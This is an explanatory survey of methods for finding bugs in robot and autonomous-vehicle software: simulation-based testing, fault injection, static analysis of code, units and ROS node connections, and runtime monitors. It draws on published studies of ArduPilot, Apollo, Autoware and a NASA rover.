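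Houston, a tool built to show that a simple oracle can work, sends commands to a simulated vehicle and compares its state after each command with the state that a written model predicts. One ArduPilot bug appeared if an operator armed a drone (enabled its motors) when it was already armed. Houston sends arm, arm, disarm, arm, and reports a failure because the drone does not respond to the last command. Another bug was a missing line of code that made a parachute command also start a motor test. Houston detects it because a disarmed drone arms itself after the command, when the model predicts that it will stay disarmed. The researchers already knew about both bugs, so these examples don't show whether Houston can find unknown ones.

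### Sending bad values to a running robot

Automated Stress Testing for Autonomy Architectures (ASTAA) injects faults into messages, as some of the earlier experiments did, but to find unknown bugs in the code rather than to measure how many errors the robot tolerates. In *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software*, Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues (2018) report using it on 17 robots and robot software systems over five years and finding hundreds of bugs.

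To use ASTAA, a tester first describes the robot's messages, how to start and stop it, and rules that must always hold, such as "the robot does not move while the emergency stop is on". ASTAA then creates instructions of the form "between these two times, set this field of this message to this value". It chooses the times at random and takes the values from a list of those that often cause trouble, such as the largest possible integer or "not a number". It leaves the rest of the message stream unchanged and checks for crashes, freezes and broken rules.

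When testers alter real messages, the robot works normally until the bad value arrives. Of the 133 bugs that the researchers could classify in this respect, 74 appeared only if ordinary messages came before the bad value, after it or both. One bug appeared only when a vehicle was in reverse. The software compared the speed with the limit without removing the minus sign, so −3 m/s counted as below a limit of 2 m/s.

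Of the more than 150 bugs the researchers analysed from 11 projects, 42% were triggered by one bad value in one field, and another 22% by a single message with several bad fields. The full set of conditions behind a bug could involve 10 to 14 fields, but the live messages already met most of them. If each of 14 fields had a one-in-ten chance of being right in a message built at random, all 14 would be right in only one message in a hundred trillion.

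Some of the results were dangerous. One robot kept accelerating when its speed reading became "not a number", because its check for whether the speed was above the limit always came out false for that value. Another system froze because it reduced large angles by repeatedly subtracting a full turn, about 6.28 radians. The common 32-bit format can store numbers near a billion only in steps of 64, so subtracting 6.28 leaves such an angle unchanged and the loop never ends.

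Crashes and freezes accounted for about 69% of the bugs ASTAA found, partly because many of the systems had no written safety rules to check. On one system that had such rules, 64% of the bugs broke a rule without causing a crash or a freeze.

Developers sometimes object that such strange values would never occur in practice. One team ignored a report that a robot arm could receive an unlimited negative angle and hit its own base. A few weeks later, they accidentally triggered the bug on the real robot and badly damaged an expensive tool at the end of the arm.

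The study did not compare ASTAA with other test methods, and most of the systems were prototypes, so its results don't show how many such bugs remain in finished products. They do suggest that simple checks would help. Checks for impossible values could have prevented 58 of the bugs, and checks that related values agree could have prevented 40. Only 14 would have got past both kinds of check.

### Searching for layouts that defeat a planner

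ASTAA corrupts data inside the robot. Testers can instead search for surroundings that the planner handles badly. In *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems*, Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues (2025) did this for ANYmal, a four-legged inspection robot made by the Swiss company ANYbotics. Their tool, Surrealist, had already found failures in drones running PX4.

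An engineer gives Surrealist a starting layout, such as a narrow corridor with two obstacles, and a destination for the robot. The tool moves, resizes or rotates an obstacle, runs the simulation and records how close the robot came to hitting something. It favours the changes that brought the robot closer and repeats the process, so the layouts become harder.

The oracle classifies each run as a success, a safety stop or a timeout. A run succeeds if the robot reaches the goal in time without a collision. In a safety stop, a protective function halts the robot very near an obstacle. A timeout can happen because the search has closed the only gap and made the goal unreachable. Surrealist records the width of the gap between obstacles, which helps an engineer decide whether the robot could have got through.

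Surrealist generated a set of tests from five starting layouts. One experimental navigation program succeeded 40.3% of the time on these tests, and a newer program succeeded 71.2% of the time. Khatiri and colleagues treat this as proof that the newer program is more robust, but the comparison is biased in its favour. The search chose the test layouts because the older program did badly on them, and a different program would probably have done badly on other layouts. The researchers also generated a set of tests against the newer program, and a fairer comparison would run both programs on both sets.

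Neither figure is a failure rate for ordinary use, since the search looked for difficult layouts. The search also tends to miss failures in which the robot freezes in the middle of an open room. The robot stays far from every obstacle, so the run gets a poor score, which steers the search away from that kind of failure.

ANYbotics engineers then used the tool for six months on their released software and on four candidates to replace it. The results are confidential, but in a survey of eight engineers, respondents reported that the tool found weaknesses manual tests had missed. Setting it up took one researcher three months at about 80% of his time. Adapting the test tools took only about 600 lines of code.

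### Tracing a simulated crash to a module

A simulated crash shows that something is wrong but not where. *ROCAS*, by Feng, Ye and colleagues (2024), narrows the search by looking for small changes that prevent the crash. They tried it on 144 simulated accidents that earlier testing tools had found in Apollo and in LAV, an academic driving system.

In one type of accident, Apollo hits a car that is creeping through an intersection at 0.98 m/s. ROCAS replays the crash and makes small changes to the surroundings until it no longer happens. In this case, raising the other car's speed to 1.2 m/s is enough. ROCAS then compares the messages between modules in the crash and in the nearly identical run without one, and finds that the prediction module's output is the first to differ.

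Finally, ROCAS restores the original scene and searches for a small change to that module's settings that prevents the crash. Apollo's prediction module treats anything slower than 0.99 m/s as stationary, and lowering this threshold to 0.5 m/s avoids the crash. The change must leave the car's path before the accident much the same, because otherwise ROCAS could prevent any crash by keeping the car parked.

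Finding the module first makes the search practical because it leaves fewer settings to check. Apollo has 1,114 settings, of which 183 belong to prediction and 222 to planning. The whole process takes a little over two hours on average, while a search through all the settings failed to find a cause within 12 hours.

ROCAS found a responsible setting for 10 of the 12 accident types, and those 10 types cover 137 of the 144 accidents. It traced 89 accidents to planning, 41 to prediction and 14 to perception. Planning also had the most driving bugs in the records from Apollo. But the mix of accidents depends on what the earlier tools were designed to find. For example, all three accidents of one type came from PlanFuzz, which tests planners. In those accidents, Apollo stayed behind two stopped vehicles because it kept too large a sideways margin, although it had room to pass between them.

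Changing a setting can prevent a crash even when the original setting was not a mistake. LAV uses a neural network to estimate the probability that the car should brake, and the car brakes if the estimate exceeds 0.1. In a roundabout, a red truck looked enough like a red light to raise the estimate to about 0.2, and the car stopped unnecessarily. Raising the threshold to 0.2 prevented this. In another case, LAV responded to the wrong traffic light, and ROCAS had to raise the threshold to 0.9. With that setting, the car would brake for a light only if the network were almost certain, so it might drive through real red lights. The underlying fault is probably an error in the learned model, which changing the threshold hides but does not fix.

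Feng and colleagues tested the new settings on 200 slightly altered versions of the original scenes and found that the cars completed more of their missions. Those scenes all resemble the accidents, so they are a weak test of how the cars would behave at an ordinary red light. ROCAS also needs separate modules to compare, so for an end-to-end model it can identify the object that triggered the crash but not the part of the software responsible.

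Two types had no responsible setting. In one, other vehicles hit the stationary car from the side or from behind, and Apollo had no feature for avoiding that. In the other, LAV had no possible route to its destination, wandered off its path and hit a kerb or roadside plants. The car should have stopped, so a test that discarded every unreachable goal would have missed a real failure.

### Where simulation falls short

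Simulation has been best at finding faults in control, mission logic and planning. ASTAA's results suggest that even simpler tests can find some of these, since more than half of its bugs turned up when the researchers tested a subsystem alone, often with replayed or artificial messages. The claim that cheap simulation finds most bugs early is much less certain for faults that depend on sensing, timing or people.

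Sensors are difficult to simulate because the simulator has to imitate each sensor's errors as well as the scene. Chur and colleagues list sensor noise, friction and bending materials among the things that simulators model poorly. One developer in the 2019 survey had left out a model of the tyres, so the simulated robot cornered unrealistically at higher speeds. Another found it too slow to simulate several cameras at full resolution. Simulated flights without dust in the lidar beam's path would not have revealed the altitude-sensor problem that Amazon found in the desert, however many the company ran.

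Timing in a simulator can differ from timing on the robot's computer. The ArduPilot project runs its simulated tests at ten times normal speed, which saves time but may change the order in which events reach the software. Developers in the survey complained that the same test could give different results on different runs, which makes it hard to tell whether a fix has worked.

Simulation can partly make up for this because its tests are easy to repeat many times. Suppose two messages arrive in a harmful order in one run out of 200. Ten runs would have about a 5% chance of revealing the bug, and 600 runs would have about a 95% chance. But repetition helps only if the simulator's timing varies enough to sometimes deliver the messages in that order.

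Human behaviour is the hardest thing to simulate, because testers can build the same wrong assumptions into the simulator that developers built into the software. Uber's software did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. If simulated pedestrians cross only at crosswalks, the tests will not reveal that error. Recorded traffic contains real behaviour, but the people in it cannot respond when the robot does something new. *Thirty-One Challenges in Testing Automated Vehicles*, based on interviews with 13 experts, found that practitioners still regard many problems with simulation as unsolved, although most of these problems already appear in the research literature.

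Field tests can expose some of these faults if testers introduce difficulties gradually. *Testing Service Robots in the Field* (Ortega, Hochgeschwender and Berger, 2022) follows a ten-month test campaign for a robot that disinfects rooms with ultraviolet lamps and must switch them off when people are near. The engineers first tested whether the stationary robot could detect a person, then partly hid the person behind a desk or wall, had the person move, and set the robot moving as well. They combined detection with the full disinfection task only after these tests, so they had fewer possible causes to consider when a test failed.

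The company also ran unscripted tests, in which a developer tried to make the robot fail in real buildings. These tests found faults that the engineers' risk assessment could have missed, and the engineers added the most useful cases to week-long tests. The company built a tool to link each test run to the software version, the failures and the log files, but filling it in took so long that the small team used it only occasionally.

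## What static analysis catches

Static analysis examines source code or configuration without running it, so it needs neither a robot nor a simulator. It can flag a mistake in a branch that no test has reached, whereas a test finds only the bugs it triggers. No method can determine exactly what every program might do, so an analyser raises false alarms if it flags everything that could be a bug, and misses bugs if it skips the hard cases.

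### Memory, uninitialised values and overflow

General code checkers look for operations that would be wrong in any program, such as reading past the end of an array, using a variable before it has a value, or calculating a number too large for its storage. One technique, abstract interpretation, tracks the range of values a variable could have. For example, a line might calculate a robot's speed by dividing the distance travelled by the time since the last reading. If two readings can have the same timestamp, the range for the time starts at 0, and the analyser warns of a possible division by zero. If the developer adds a check that skips the division when the time is 0, the warning disappears. The analyser covers every possible time without running the line, but it does not check that the distance is correct.

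Static analysis can also miss a value that is initialised but wrong for the robot. MAVROS joint readings had a default timestamp of zero, so other nodes discarded them as stale. A check for uninitialised variables would not flag the timestamp, because zero counts as an initialised value.

Other checkers search for risky patterns. CodeQL turns a program into a database that records, among other things, which values flow into which calculations, then runs queries on it. *Unveiling Security Weaknesses in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) used it on successive releases of Autoware, Apollo and AirSim, a simulator for drones and cars. The search covered 37 kinds of weakness, mostly from lists of common security problems, and 12 of those kinds turned up. Integer overflow accounted for 59.6% of the findings and missing checks on input for 16.1%.

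One overflow was in Autoware code that keeps a selected region inside a camera image. The code adds the region's left edge to its width and compares the sum with the width of the image. ROS stores both numbers as unsigned 32-bit integers, which wrap round to zero after 4,294,967,295. If a corrupted message gives a left edge of 4,294,967,000 and a width of 640, the sum becomes 344. The check passes, and the program continues with a region billions of pixels outside the image. No real camera would produce that left edge, so the bug matters only if another fault has already occurred.

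One bug in Apollo can occur without corrupted data. The code subtracts a required number of laps from the number driven and should report 0 if the result is negative. But it uses unsigned integers, which cannot be negative, so 2 − 3 gives about 18 quintillion, and the program reports that instead.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the weaknesses have a tangible effect on driving systems, but their evidence for this is weak. They reported six problems to developers, two in Autoware and four in Apollo, and Autoware's developers fixed their two within a month. The fixes show that the developers agreed the code was wrong, not that the faulty code ever changed how a car drove. The team also checked a sample of the findings by hand. Two researchers agreed closely on which were real, but their agreement doesn't measure the false-alarm rate.

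The findings are also in different parts of the code from the recorded bugs. CodeQL reported an average of one problem per release in Autoware's planning code. In Apollo's main modules, 54% of the findings were in sensor drivers. Planning is not listed separately, so it can account for at most the 8% that Cheng and colleagues group under "others", but it had 38% of Apollo's bugs in the 2019 count. Queries written to find security weaknesses are good at finding careless handling of raw data, but they do not test driving decisions such as whether to change lanes.

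### Checking physical units

A compiler will add any two decimal numbers, even if one is a distance and the other a speed. Suppose a developer wants to estimate where a robot will be in half a second and writes:

```
float d = pose.position.x;
float v = odom.twist.twist.linear.x;
float ahead = d + v;
```

Static analysis can catch code that mixes physical units, such as code that adds a velocity to a position without first multiplying it by the elapsed time. A robot moving at 2 m/s travels 1 m in half a second, but this mistake adds 2 to its position. *Lightweight Detection of Physical Unit Inconsistencies without Program Annotations* (Ore, Detweiler and Elbaum, 2017) describes a checker that finds such mistakes without asking developers to label their variables. It relies on the units already defined for standard ROS messages, such as metres for position and metres per second for linear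 velocity. Ore and colleagues spent three to four days building a table of units for 246 message fields, which works for any program that uses those messages.

The checker looks up `position.x` in the table and records that `d` is in metres. It then records that `v` is in metres per second, stored as metres to the power 1 and seconds to the power −1. The third line adds the two variables, but quantities can be added only if all their unit powers match. The powers of seconds differ, so the checker reports an addition of inconsistent units. It marks the report as high confidence because it has recorded units for both variables.

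The correct line is `d + v * dt`, where `dt` is a time in seconds. Multiplying `v`, in metres per second, by `dt` gives metres, which match `d`. If the developer writes `d + v * 0.5`, which is also correct, the checker has no unit for 0.5 and raises a low-confidence warning.

Ore and colleagues ran the checker on 213 open-source ROS systems with 934,124 lines of code, which took 108 minutes on a laptop. They then read the code behind every report.

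| Confidence | Reports | Real inconsistencies | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 46 | 40 (87%) | 6 |
| Low | 171 | 64 (37%) | 107 |

About 11% of the systems had unit inconsistencies. Only five of the 40 high-confidence cases were additions like the one in the example. In 33, a single variable held different units at different points in the program, which may be harmless. The researchers could not count the inconsistencies that the checker missed.

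One of the reports concerned a robot called Romeo, whose code added metres to square metres when calculating the distance to its goal. The developers corrected the error as soon as the researchers asked about it.

In *Phys*, Kate, Ore and colleagues extended the method to variables that do not come from ROS messages. Their checker uses clues such as variable names and assignments. If a variable's name contains "speed", it is probably a speed, with a confidence of 0.7, while an assignment from a variable with a known unit has a confidence of 0.95. The checker combines the clues and picks the most likely unit. On 90 files, it found about twice as many inconsistencies as the earlier checker, and 85.3% of its reports were real.

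Static analysis found a unit error in the control code for a four-wheeled robot called Summit XL. The code compared a wheel's measured rotation, in radians per second, with a target in metres per second. If the wheel's radius is 0.1 m, a request for 1 m/s should make it turn at 10 radians per second, but the controller aims for 1, and the robot moves at a tenth of the requested speed. Because the wheel still turns in the right direction, engineers often assume the controller isn't sensitive enough and increase its sensitivity, which can make the robot unstable.

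In another example on the tool's web page, a developer types a plus sign instead of a multiplication sign, so the program calculates the distance to a point (*x*, *y*) as √(*x*² + *y* + *y*). For a point at (3, 4), the result is 4.1 m instead of 5 m, which a developer might not notice. For a point at (1, −4), the program takes the square root of −7 and gets "not a number". Any check for whether the robot is close enough to its goal will then fail, however close the robot gets.

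### When a unit mismatch is not a bug

In the evaluation by Ore and colleagues, 87% of the reports identified real unit mismatches, but not all of these were bugs. They asked ten people from six robotics laboratories whether each of eight mismatches was a problem. Of the 80 answers, 56% were "yes", 34% were "maybe" and 10% were "no".

*Is it a Bug?*, by Canelas, Tabor and colleagues, examined 180 unit mismatches reported by the tool Phys and found that only a minority were ordinary programming mistakes. In one of those, the developer correctly divided the change in a robot's heading by the elapsed time, with a guard against division by zero, but then put the undivided change into the message. If the program runs 50 times a second and the robot is turning at 1 radian per second, the message gives its rate of turn as 0.02. A general checker would not flag this code because the division is safe.

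Many of the other mismatches were deliberate. On a robot that steers by varying its wheel speeds, the left wheel's speed is the forward speed minus the turn rate times half the distance between the wheels. Programs often leave out the half-distance and subtract the turn rate directly. Canelas and colleagues regard this as standard practice that a checker should ignore, because frequent false alarms make developers stop trusting the tool.

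But the shortcut is correct only if later code scales the result. On a base with wheels 0.46 m apart, the unscaled shortcut would turn the robot about 4.3 times as fast as requested. Phys analyses one file at a time, so it cannot detect scaling in another file, and a developer would have to check for it.

Unit checkers can also miss errors of scale. Phys records centimetres and metres as the same unit because both are lengths. It would therefore miss the bug described earlier, in which a planner reads a speed in metres per second as kilometres per hour. Canelas and colleagues mention SA4U, a checker for drones that can distinguish millimetres from metres, but it needs data from running the vehicle.

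Two heights can both be in metres but measured from different points, as in the ArduPilot bug that confused altitude above sea level with altitude above the launch site. *PHYSFRAME* (2021) checks coordinate frames the way other tools check units. It reported 190 problems in 180 ROS projects, of which 154 (81%) were real.

### Checking how nodes are connected

A tool that checks the connections in a ROS system has to combine information from many files, because the source code contains the topic names and the launch files can rename them. HAROS, an open-source analysis framework for ROS, does this by following roughly the steps that ROS takes at start-up. *Static-time Extraction and Analysis of the ROS Computation Graph*, by Santos, Cunha and Macedo, describes how HAROS reads the launch files to find which programs will run and which names will change. It searches each program's source code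 for the calls that publish or subscribe to a topic, then applies the renamings and draws a graph of the connections.

HAROS shows two nodes as connected if one publishes on "monologue", the launch file renames that topic to "chatter", and the other subscribes to "chatter". It cannot determine a name that a program reads from the keyboard, so it puts a question mark in the graph and highlights the possible matches. Developers can write short queries to search the graph for patterns they consider wrong. A query for renamings of topics that a node never uses would have caught the Kobuki launch file that stopped the robot from moving.

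In *ROSDiscover*, Timperley, Dürschmid and colleagues take a similar approach but supply the rules themselves. One rule requires each connection to have matching topic names and compatible message types. The researchers also wrote models by hand for standard ROS packages that were too complicated to analyse automatically.

Researchers collected 29 connection and parameter bugs from five open-source projects, 12 of them in Autoware. In one Autoware bug, the developers dropped the ending "_class" from several topic names in the program that publishes the road map. They forgot to make the same change in three programs that read the map, including one that sets the car's speed. All the programs still ran, but those three received no map data. The developers took two months to find and fix the bug. A checker that ran on every code change could have reported the broken connections on the day they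 appeared.

ROSDiscover analyses only C++, although many ROS programs are in Python, and both connection checkers were built for the first generation of ROS. They also have no record of which connections the developers intended. ROS allows a node to publish on a topic that nothing reads, and developers often rely on this for optional data. A checker that reports every unread topic therefore produces many false alarms, but one that ignores them all can miss a misspelled topic name. Bugs like the Autoware one are easier to detect because they leave a subscriber with no publisher, which is more often a mistake.

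### Four methods on one Mars rover

Few experiments compare static analysis with other methods on the same robot software. NASA's Ames Research Center ran one on the software of K9, an experimental Mars rover. *Experimental Evaluation of Verification and Validation Tools on Martian Rover Software* (Brat, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, 2004) describes how eight computer scientists worked in pairs, with each pair using one method. The pairs had 16 hours for each of three successive versions of the program that carries out the rover's plans.

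The organisers put back real bugs that the developers had fixed. Ten of these could occur in the test version. Four were deadlocks, in which parts of the program wait for each other forever, and one was a data race, in which two parts use the same data at once without coordination. The other five made the rover carry out a plan wrongly.

| Method | How it works | What the pair found |
|---|---|---|
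| Ordinary testing | run plans and compare the output with what should happen | missed at least five of the ten bugs: two deadlocks, the data race and two errors triggered by badly formed plans |
| Runtime analysis | record one run and look for deadlocks or races that a different order of events could cause | the data race in every version and all but one of the deadlocks; did best on plan errors |
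| Model checking | explore the possible orders in which the parts of the program can run | almost all the bugs, including a deadlock that no other pair found |
| Static analysis | examine the code for operations that could fail | not comparable, because this pair had different code and different bugs |

The ranking of the first three methods is less certain than it appears in the table. The participants also found 18 previously unknown bugs. The testing and runtime analysis pairs found nearly all of them, while the model-checking pair found only two, both also found by another pair. Brat and colleagues excluded these bugs because they could not tell how many were separate mistakes. The model-checking pair also raised more false alarms at first, although the number fell as they learned the code. With only two people per method, differences in skill could account for much of the result.

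The static-analysis pair used PolySpace, a commercial tool based on abstract interpretation, on a version of the program translated into C. PolySpace colours each operation green if it is safe, red if it always fails, grey if it is unreachable, and orange if it might fail or the analysis is inconclusive. The tool ran out of memory at its highest precision setting, so the pair had to use a low one, and a run still generally took about eight hours.

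The number of orange marks overwhelmed the people using PolySpace. They overlooked some obvious errors and reported many that were not real. But sorting through the warnings made them read the code closely, and in doing so they found four logic mistakes that nobody had planted and that PolySpace is not designed to detect.

The organisers gave this pair different bugs because those from the rover's own history were unsuitable for static analysis. The developers had needed to fix deadlocks, races and plans that executed incorrectly, but PolySpace checks for invalid memory access, overflow and similar errors. The experiment is more than 20 years old, but CodeQL's findings in Apollo show the same mismatch.

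### What static analysis tends to miss

Static analysis can miss a wrong algorithm because the algorithm's code can be entirely valid. An analyser could have checked for overflows in Uber's code for predicting pedestrians' paths, but without a description of how pedestrians behave, it could not have detected that the code left out people who cross between crosswalks.

Bad tuning is hard to detect with static analysis because a badly chosen value can still be valid. The speed threshold in Apollo's prediction module that led to a simulated crash was a valid number, as was the lower threshold that avoided it. Similarly, a controller sensitivity setting that makes one robot steer smoothly can make a heavier one swing from side to side.

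Analysers can find some timing bugs, and PolySpace checks for data that several parts of a program share without protection. But the age of an object list when the planner reads it depends on the computer's load and the order in which messages arrive, neither of which is in the source code.

Static analysis also cannot detect most errors made by learned models. An analyser can check the code that prepares a camera image for a neural network, but not whether the network will recognise a person pushing a bicycle.

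*Understanding Misconfigurations in ROS* points out that the correct setting often depends on the robot's hardware and the place where it works. For example, a lidar mounting angle that is wrong by 2° looks just as plausible in a file as the right one. The study sorted developers' questions into 50 kinds of misconfiguration and found that existing techniques did not cover 27 of them. Some kinds are much more common than others, so the share of mistakes that go undetected could be higher or lower than 54%.

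Published bug counts allow a rough estimate of how many bugs static analysis could catch. The estimate below counts every bug in the classes that existing checkers look for, which generously assumes that the checkers would find them all.

| Bug record | Classes counted as reachable | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| ROBUST, 221 bugs | run-time configuration (28), type errors (about 18) | up to 21% |
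| ROS 2 interaction bugs, 121 | wrongly connected programs (23) | 19% |
| ArduPilot and PX4, 277 bugs | memory (13), unit conversions (about 18) | 11% |
| Apollo and Autoware to 2019, 140 bugs that affected driving | configuration (5), memory (1), concurrency (1) | 5% |

The drone figure falls to 5% if the checker cannot tell centimetres from metres, as it may need to for many of the unit conversions. The car figure is the lowest because half of those 140 bugs were wrongly implemented algorithms.

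The estimates could also be too low. ROBUST has 123 general programming faults, and static analysis would catch some of them, such as uninitialised variables. Developers who already use static analysis fix some bugs before anyone reports them, so those bugs never enter the records.

Memory bugs are a small share of all bugs but nearly a fifth of the dangerous ones in the drone record, so a checker that found only memory errors would be more useful on a drone than one would expect from the bug count alone.

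## What assertions and runtime monitors catch

A check that runs alongside the robot's software can show how old a list of objects is when the planner reads it, or whether a real robot turns left when told to, which static analysis cannot. The check may be one line inside a function, a program that reads messages between nodes, or a separate controller that takes over the motors. A check close to the mistake catches it early but covers little else. A check on the whole robot's motion covers many kinds of bug, but detects them only after the motion has started to go wrong.

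### Checks inside one program

An assertion states a condition that must be true at one point in the code. The driver that reversed some of the Kobuki base's turns after losing a fraction could have contained this one:

```
assert(speed * radius * turn_rate >= 0);
```

The base turns left when speed and radius have the same sign, and a positive turn rate means a left turn was requested, so the product of speed, radius and turn rate can be negative only if the base is about to turn the wrong way. In the earlier example, the correct values give −58 × −1 × 0.5 = 29. The wrong ones give 57 × −1 × 0.5 = −28.5, and the assertion fails before the command reaches the wheels. Nobody has to judge the robot's movement, so the check avoids the test oracle problem.

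The developer also has to choose what happens when a check fails. In C++ a failed `assert` ends the program, and many teams compile the released version without assertions. Ending a motor driver program stops the robot only if the wheels halt when commands cease, so it would be safer to send a speed of zero and report the error. The wording of the condition also matters. The robot that kept accelerating when its speed became "not a number" checked whether the speed was above the limit, which is false for that value. The seemingly equivalent rule "unless speed is at or below the limit, slow down" would have worked, because that comparison is also false.

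Dynamic memory checkers add such conditions automatically. They instrument a program so that it reports when it uses memory it has already released or when two threads access the same data without coordinating. AWS Robotics' *Introducing ROS2 Sanitizer Report and Analysis* describes running a memory checker and a thread checker on 83,760 lines of core ROS 2 code in 2019. The memory checker produced 1,128 reports, which the team reduced to 37 distinct problems by removing duplicates: 34 memory leaks and three uses of released memory. The team reduced the thread checker's 7,656 reports to 61, including 47 data races and 10 potential deadlocks.

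Of the team's 21 proposed fixes, 17 were to test code and four to ROS itself, so few of the problems could have affected a robot. The checkers slow programs so much that AWS Robotics considers them practical only during tests, and they examine only the code that the tests run. The Navigation2 crash in which a node released a map while still reading it would show up only if a test sent a new map and a laser scan at nearly the same time.

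In *Detecting Errors in A Humanoid Robot*, Inoue, Kanehiro and colleagues (2018) tried runtime error detection and static analysis on a humanoid, in simulation and on the robot itself. Ordinary memory errors made the robot fail. Runtime detectors found such errors, within the limits set by the robot's real-time deadlines, while static analysis tools were of comparatively little use. This is one team's experience with one robot, but it fits NASA's rover comparison, where runtime analysis also did well.

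### Rules for messages

A monitor can also intercept messages between two nodes. *ROSRV* (Huang, Erdogan and colleagues, 2014) describes monitors for LandShark, an unmanned ground vehicle with a paintball gun and no software to prevent it from shooting itself. One monitor read the gun's angle from one topic and discarded any trigger message that arrived while the gun pointed at the vehicle. Another could reduce an acceleration command that would tip the vehicle over.

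ROSRV replaced the program that lets ROS nodes find one another, which tied it to one version of ROS. *ROSMonitoring* (Ferrando, Cardoso and colleagues, 2020) instead renames topics in the launch file, as the fault-injection tools do. The sending node publishes on the renamed topic, and the monitor passes each message to a separate program, the oracle, which checks it against a rule. If the message is acceptable, the monitor republishes it under the original name. On a simulated Mars rover, the rule limited speed to 10 in a turn and 15 in a straight line, and the monitor discarded commands that exceeded these limits.

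Rules about a single message are simple. Many safety rules concern an order of events, and engineers write these in temporal logic. Here is one for a small warehouse robot, first in words: whenever the scanner reports an obstacle closer than 0.5 m, the software must command a speed of 0.1 m/s or less within 0.3 seconds. With *d* for the distance and *v* for the commanded speed, that becomes

G (*d* < 0.5 → F<sub>[0, 0.3]</sub> *v* ≤ 0.1)

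G means "at every moment", the arrow means "implies", and F with a time range means "at some moment within that range". The trace below is invented.

| Time (s) | Message | What the monitor does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | obstacle at 0.61 m | nothing |
| 0.1 | command 0.8 m/s | nothing |
| 0.2 | obstacle at 0.45 m | starts a countdown ending at 0.5 s |
| 0.3 | command 0.4 m/s | lets the countdown run |
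| 0.4 | command 0 m/s | cancels the countdown, as the rule is met |
| 0.9 | obstacle at 0.64 m | nothing |
| 1.0 | command 0.8 m/s | nothing |
| 1.2 | obstacle at 0.48 m | starts a countdown ending at 1.5 s |
| 1.3 | command 0.8 m/s | lets the countdown run |
| 1.5 | none | raises an alarm |

No message arrives at 1.5 s, so the monitor needs its own clock. Without one, it would raise the alarm only when the next message arrived, which might never happen if the planner had crashed.

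The rule also has a loophole. A planner that alternates between 0.8 m/s and zero every tenth of a second meets it perfectly while the robot moves towards the obstacle at an average of 0.4 m/s. Closing the gap takes a longer formula:

G (*d* < 0.5 → F<sub>[0, 0.3]</sub> (*v* ≤ 0.1 W *d* ≥ 0.5))

W requires the left side to stay true until the right side becomes true, if it ever does. Mistakes like this are one reason Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring ROS2*, generate monitors from requirements written in a restricted form of English. They warn that an error in the monitoring software threatens the whole mission.

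### What message monitors cost

Runtime monitors slow message passing. ROSRV added a delay of a few milliseconds per message in a system with a little over ten nodes. Ferrando and colleagues stress-tested their tool with ten nodes that all exchanged messages. At 1,000 messages a second, the monitors added almost no overhead. At 5,000, a single monitor added about 270%, while ten monitors, one per topic, added about 9%. At 10,000, even ten monitors could not keep up.

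The test used a rule that was trivial to check and always satisfied, so a complicated rule would probably reach these limits sooner. At 5,000 messages a second, messages could also be delayed by several seconds. If the monitor is four seconds behind, a robot driving at 1 m/s travels four metres before the alarm. The remedy is to monitor only the topics that a rule needs. A monitor can easily handle velocity commands at 50 a second, but it may not keep up with a whole robot's sensor traffic.

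Messages on different topics can arrive out of order, which can also make a monitor report an error that never happened. *ROSMonitoring 2.0* (Ghaffari Saadat, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drone that publishes its battery percentage on one topic and a status such as "critical" on another. The monitor may receive the status before the percentage that explains it. The extension described in the paper holds messages back until it has at least one from every topic, then releases the oldest.

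They prove that this restores the original order, but it can also make the robot wait forever. If the monitor holds back the battery percentage until a status arrives, and the battery program needs the percentage to work out the status, neither message is delivered. If messages stop arriving on one topic, the monitor also stops checking every topic it orders together with that one. A separate check that messages are still arriving would catch this.

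Recent work extends monitoring to ROS actions, which are requests for long tasks that report progress and can be cancelled, such as driving to a room. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (2026) applies this to a wheeled robot with an arm, whose navigation and arm-planning software run independently. The monitor can enforce rules that depend on both, for example by refusing a request to extend the arm while the base is driving.

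*Runtime Verification and Field-Based Testing for ROS-Based Robotic Systems* (Caldas, Piñera García and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes online monitors, which check a robot as it runs, from offline monitors, which check its recordings afterwards. An offline monitor cannot stop an accident, but it also cannot delay a message or block a good command. Eight of the paper's 20 guidelines are for developers, who have to build the software so that others can monitor it.

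### Comparing commands with motion

Rules that check messages miss a robot that receives the right command and does something else. For the ROS controller that reported its rotation backwards, a monitor comparing the reported rotation with a gyroscope reading would detect opposite signs the first time the robot actually turned.

A monitor can also use a model of the robot's physics to predict the next speed or position, then subtract the measured value. The difference stays small during normal operation. Suppose a base should reach 0.5 m/s one second after a command, but the measured wheel speed is 0.1 m/s. The difference is 0.4 m/s, which would raise an alarm if the threshold were 0.2 m/s. The cause might be a wrong number in the driver, a worn motor or a heavy load, and the alarm does not distinguish between them.

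The simplest physical rules come straight from the robot's manual. In *Detecting Execution Anomalies As an Oracle for Autonomy Software Robustness*, Katz, Hutchison and colleagues wrote some for Fetch, a commercial warehouse robot whose torso slides up and down. One rule, written in seven lines of Python, reports a violation if the torso moves faster than 0.1, pushes with a force above 450 or leaves the range from 0 to 0.4. Even so, they say people are very bad at writing such rules accurately and completely.

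### Detectors that learn what is normal

That difficulty motivates detectors that need no written rules. Katz, Hutchison and colleagues recorded normal simulated runs of Fetch and a research robot, and summarised each run by counts such as the number of instructions executed and memory writes. An algorithm grouped similar runs into clusters. A new run's score is its distance from the centre of the nearest cluster, divided by the average distance of that cluster's members from the centre. A score above 1 counts as an anomaly. For test runs, they replayed recorded messages with extreme values inserted. They treated the hand-written rules as ground truth for which runs were unsafe.

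The best version caught every unsafe run on the research robot, with no false alarms. On Fetch it caught half, and a quarter of its alarms were false. Checking only whether a program crashed would have caught 44% of unsafe runs on the research robot and 6% on Fetch. The method does not read data values, so it can miss a speed limit violation if the code runs as usual. The threshold also looks strict for daily use, because most clusters have normal members that lie further from the centre than average and would score above 1.

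Katz, Timperley and Le Goues (2022), in *Using Dynamic Binary Instrumentation to Detect Failures in Robotics Software*, trained a classifier on 1,778 simulated ArduPilot flights, 120 of which failed because of faults they had introduced. Checking each flight after it ended, the classifier detected 90% of the faulty flights, and 99% of the flights it flagged were faulty. When trained on one release of ArduPilot and tested on the next, it still detected 82% of them.

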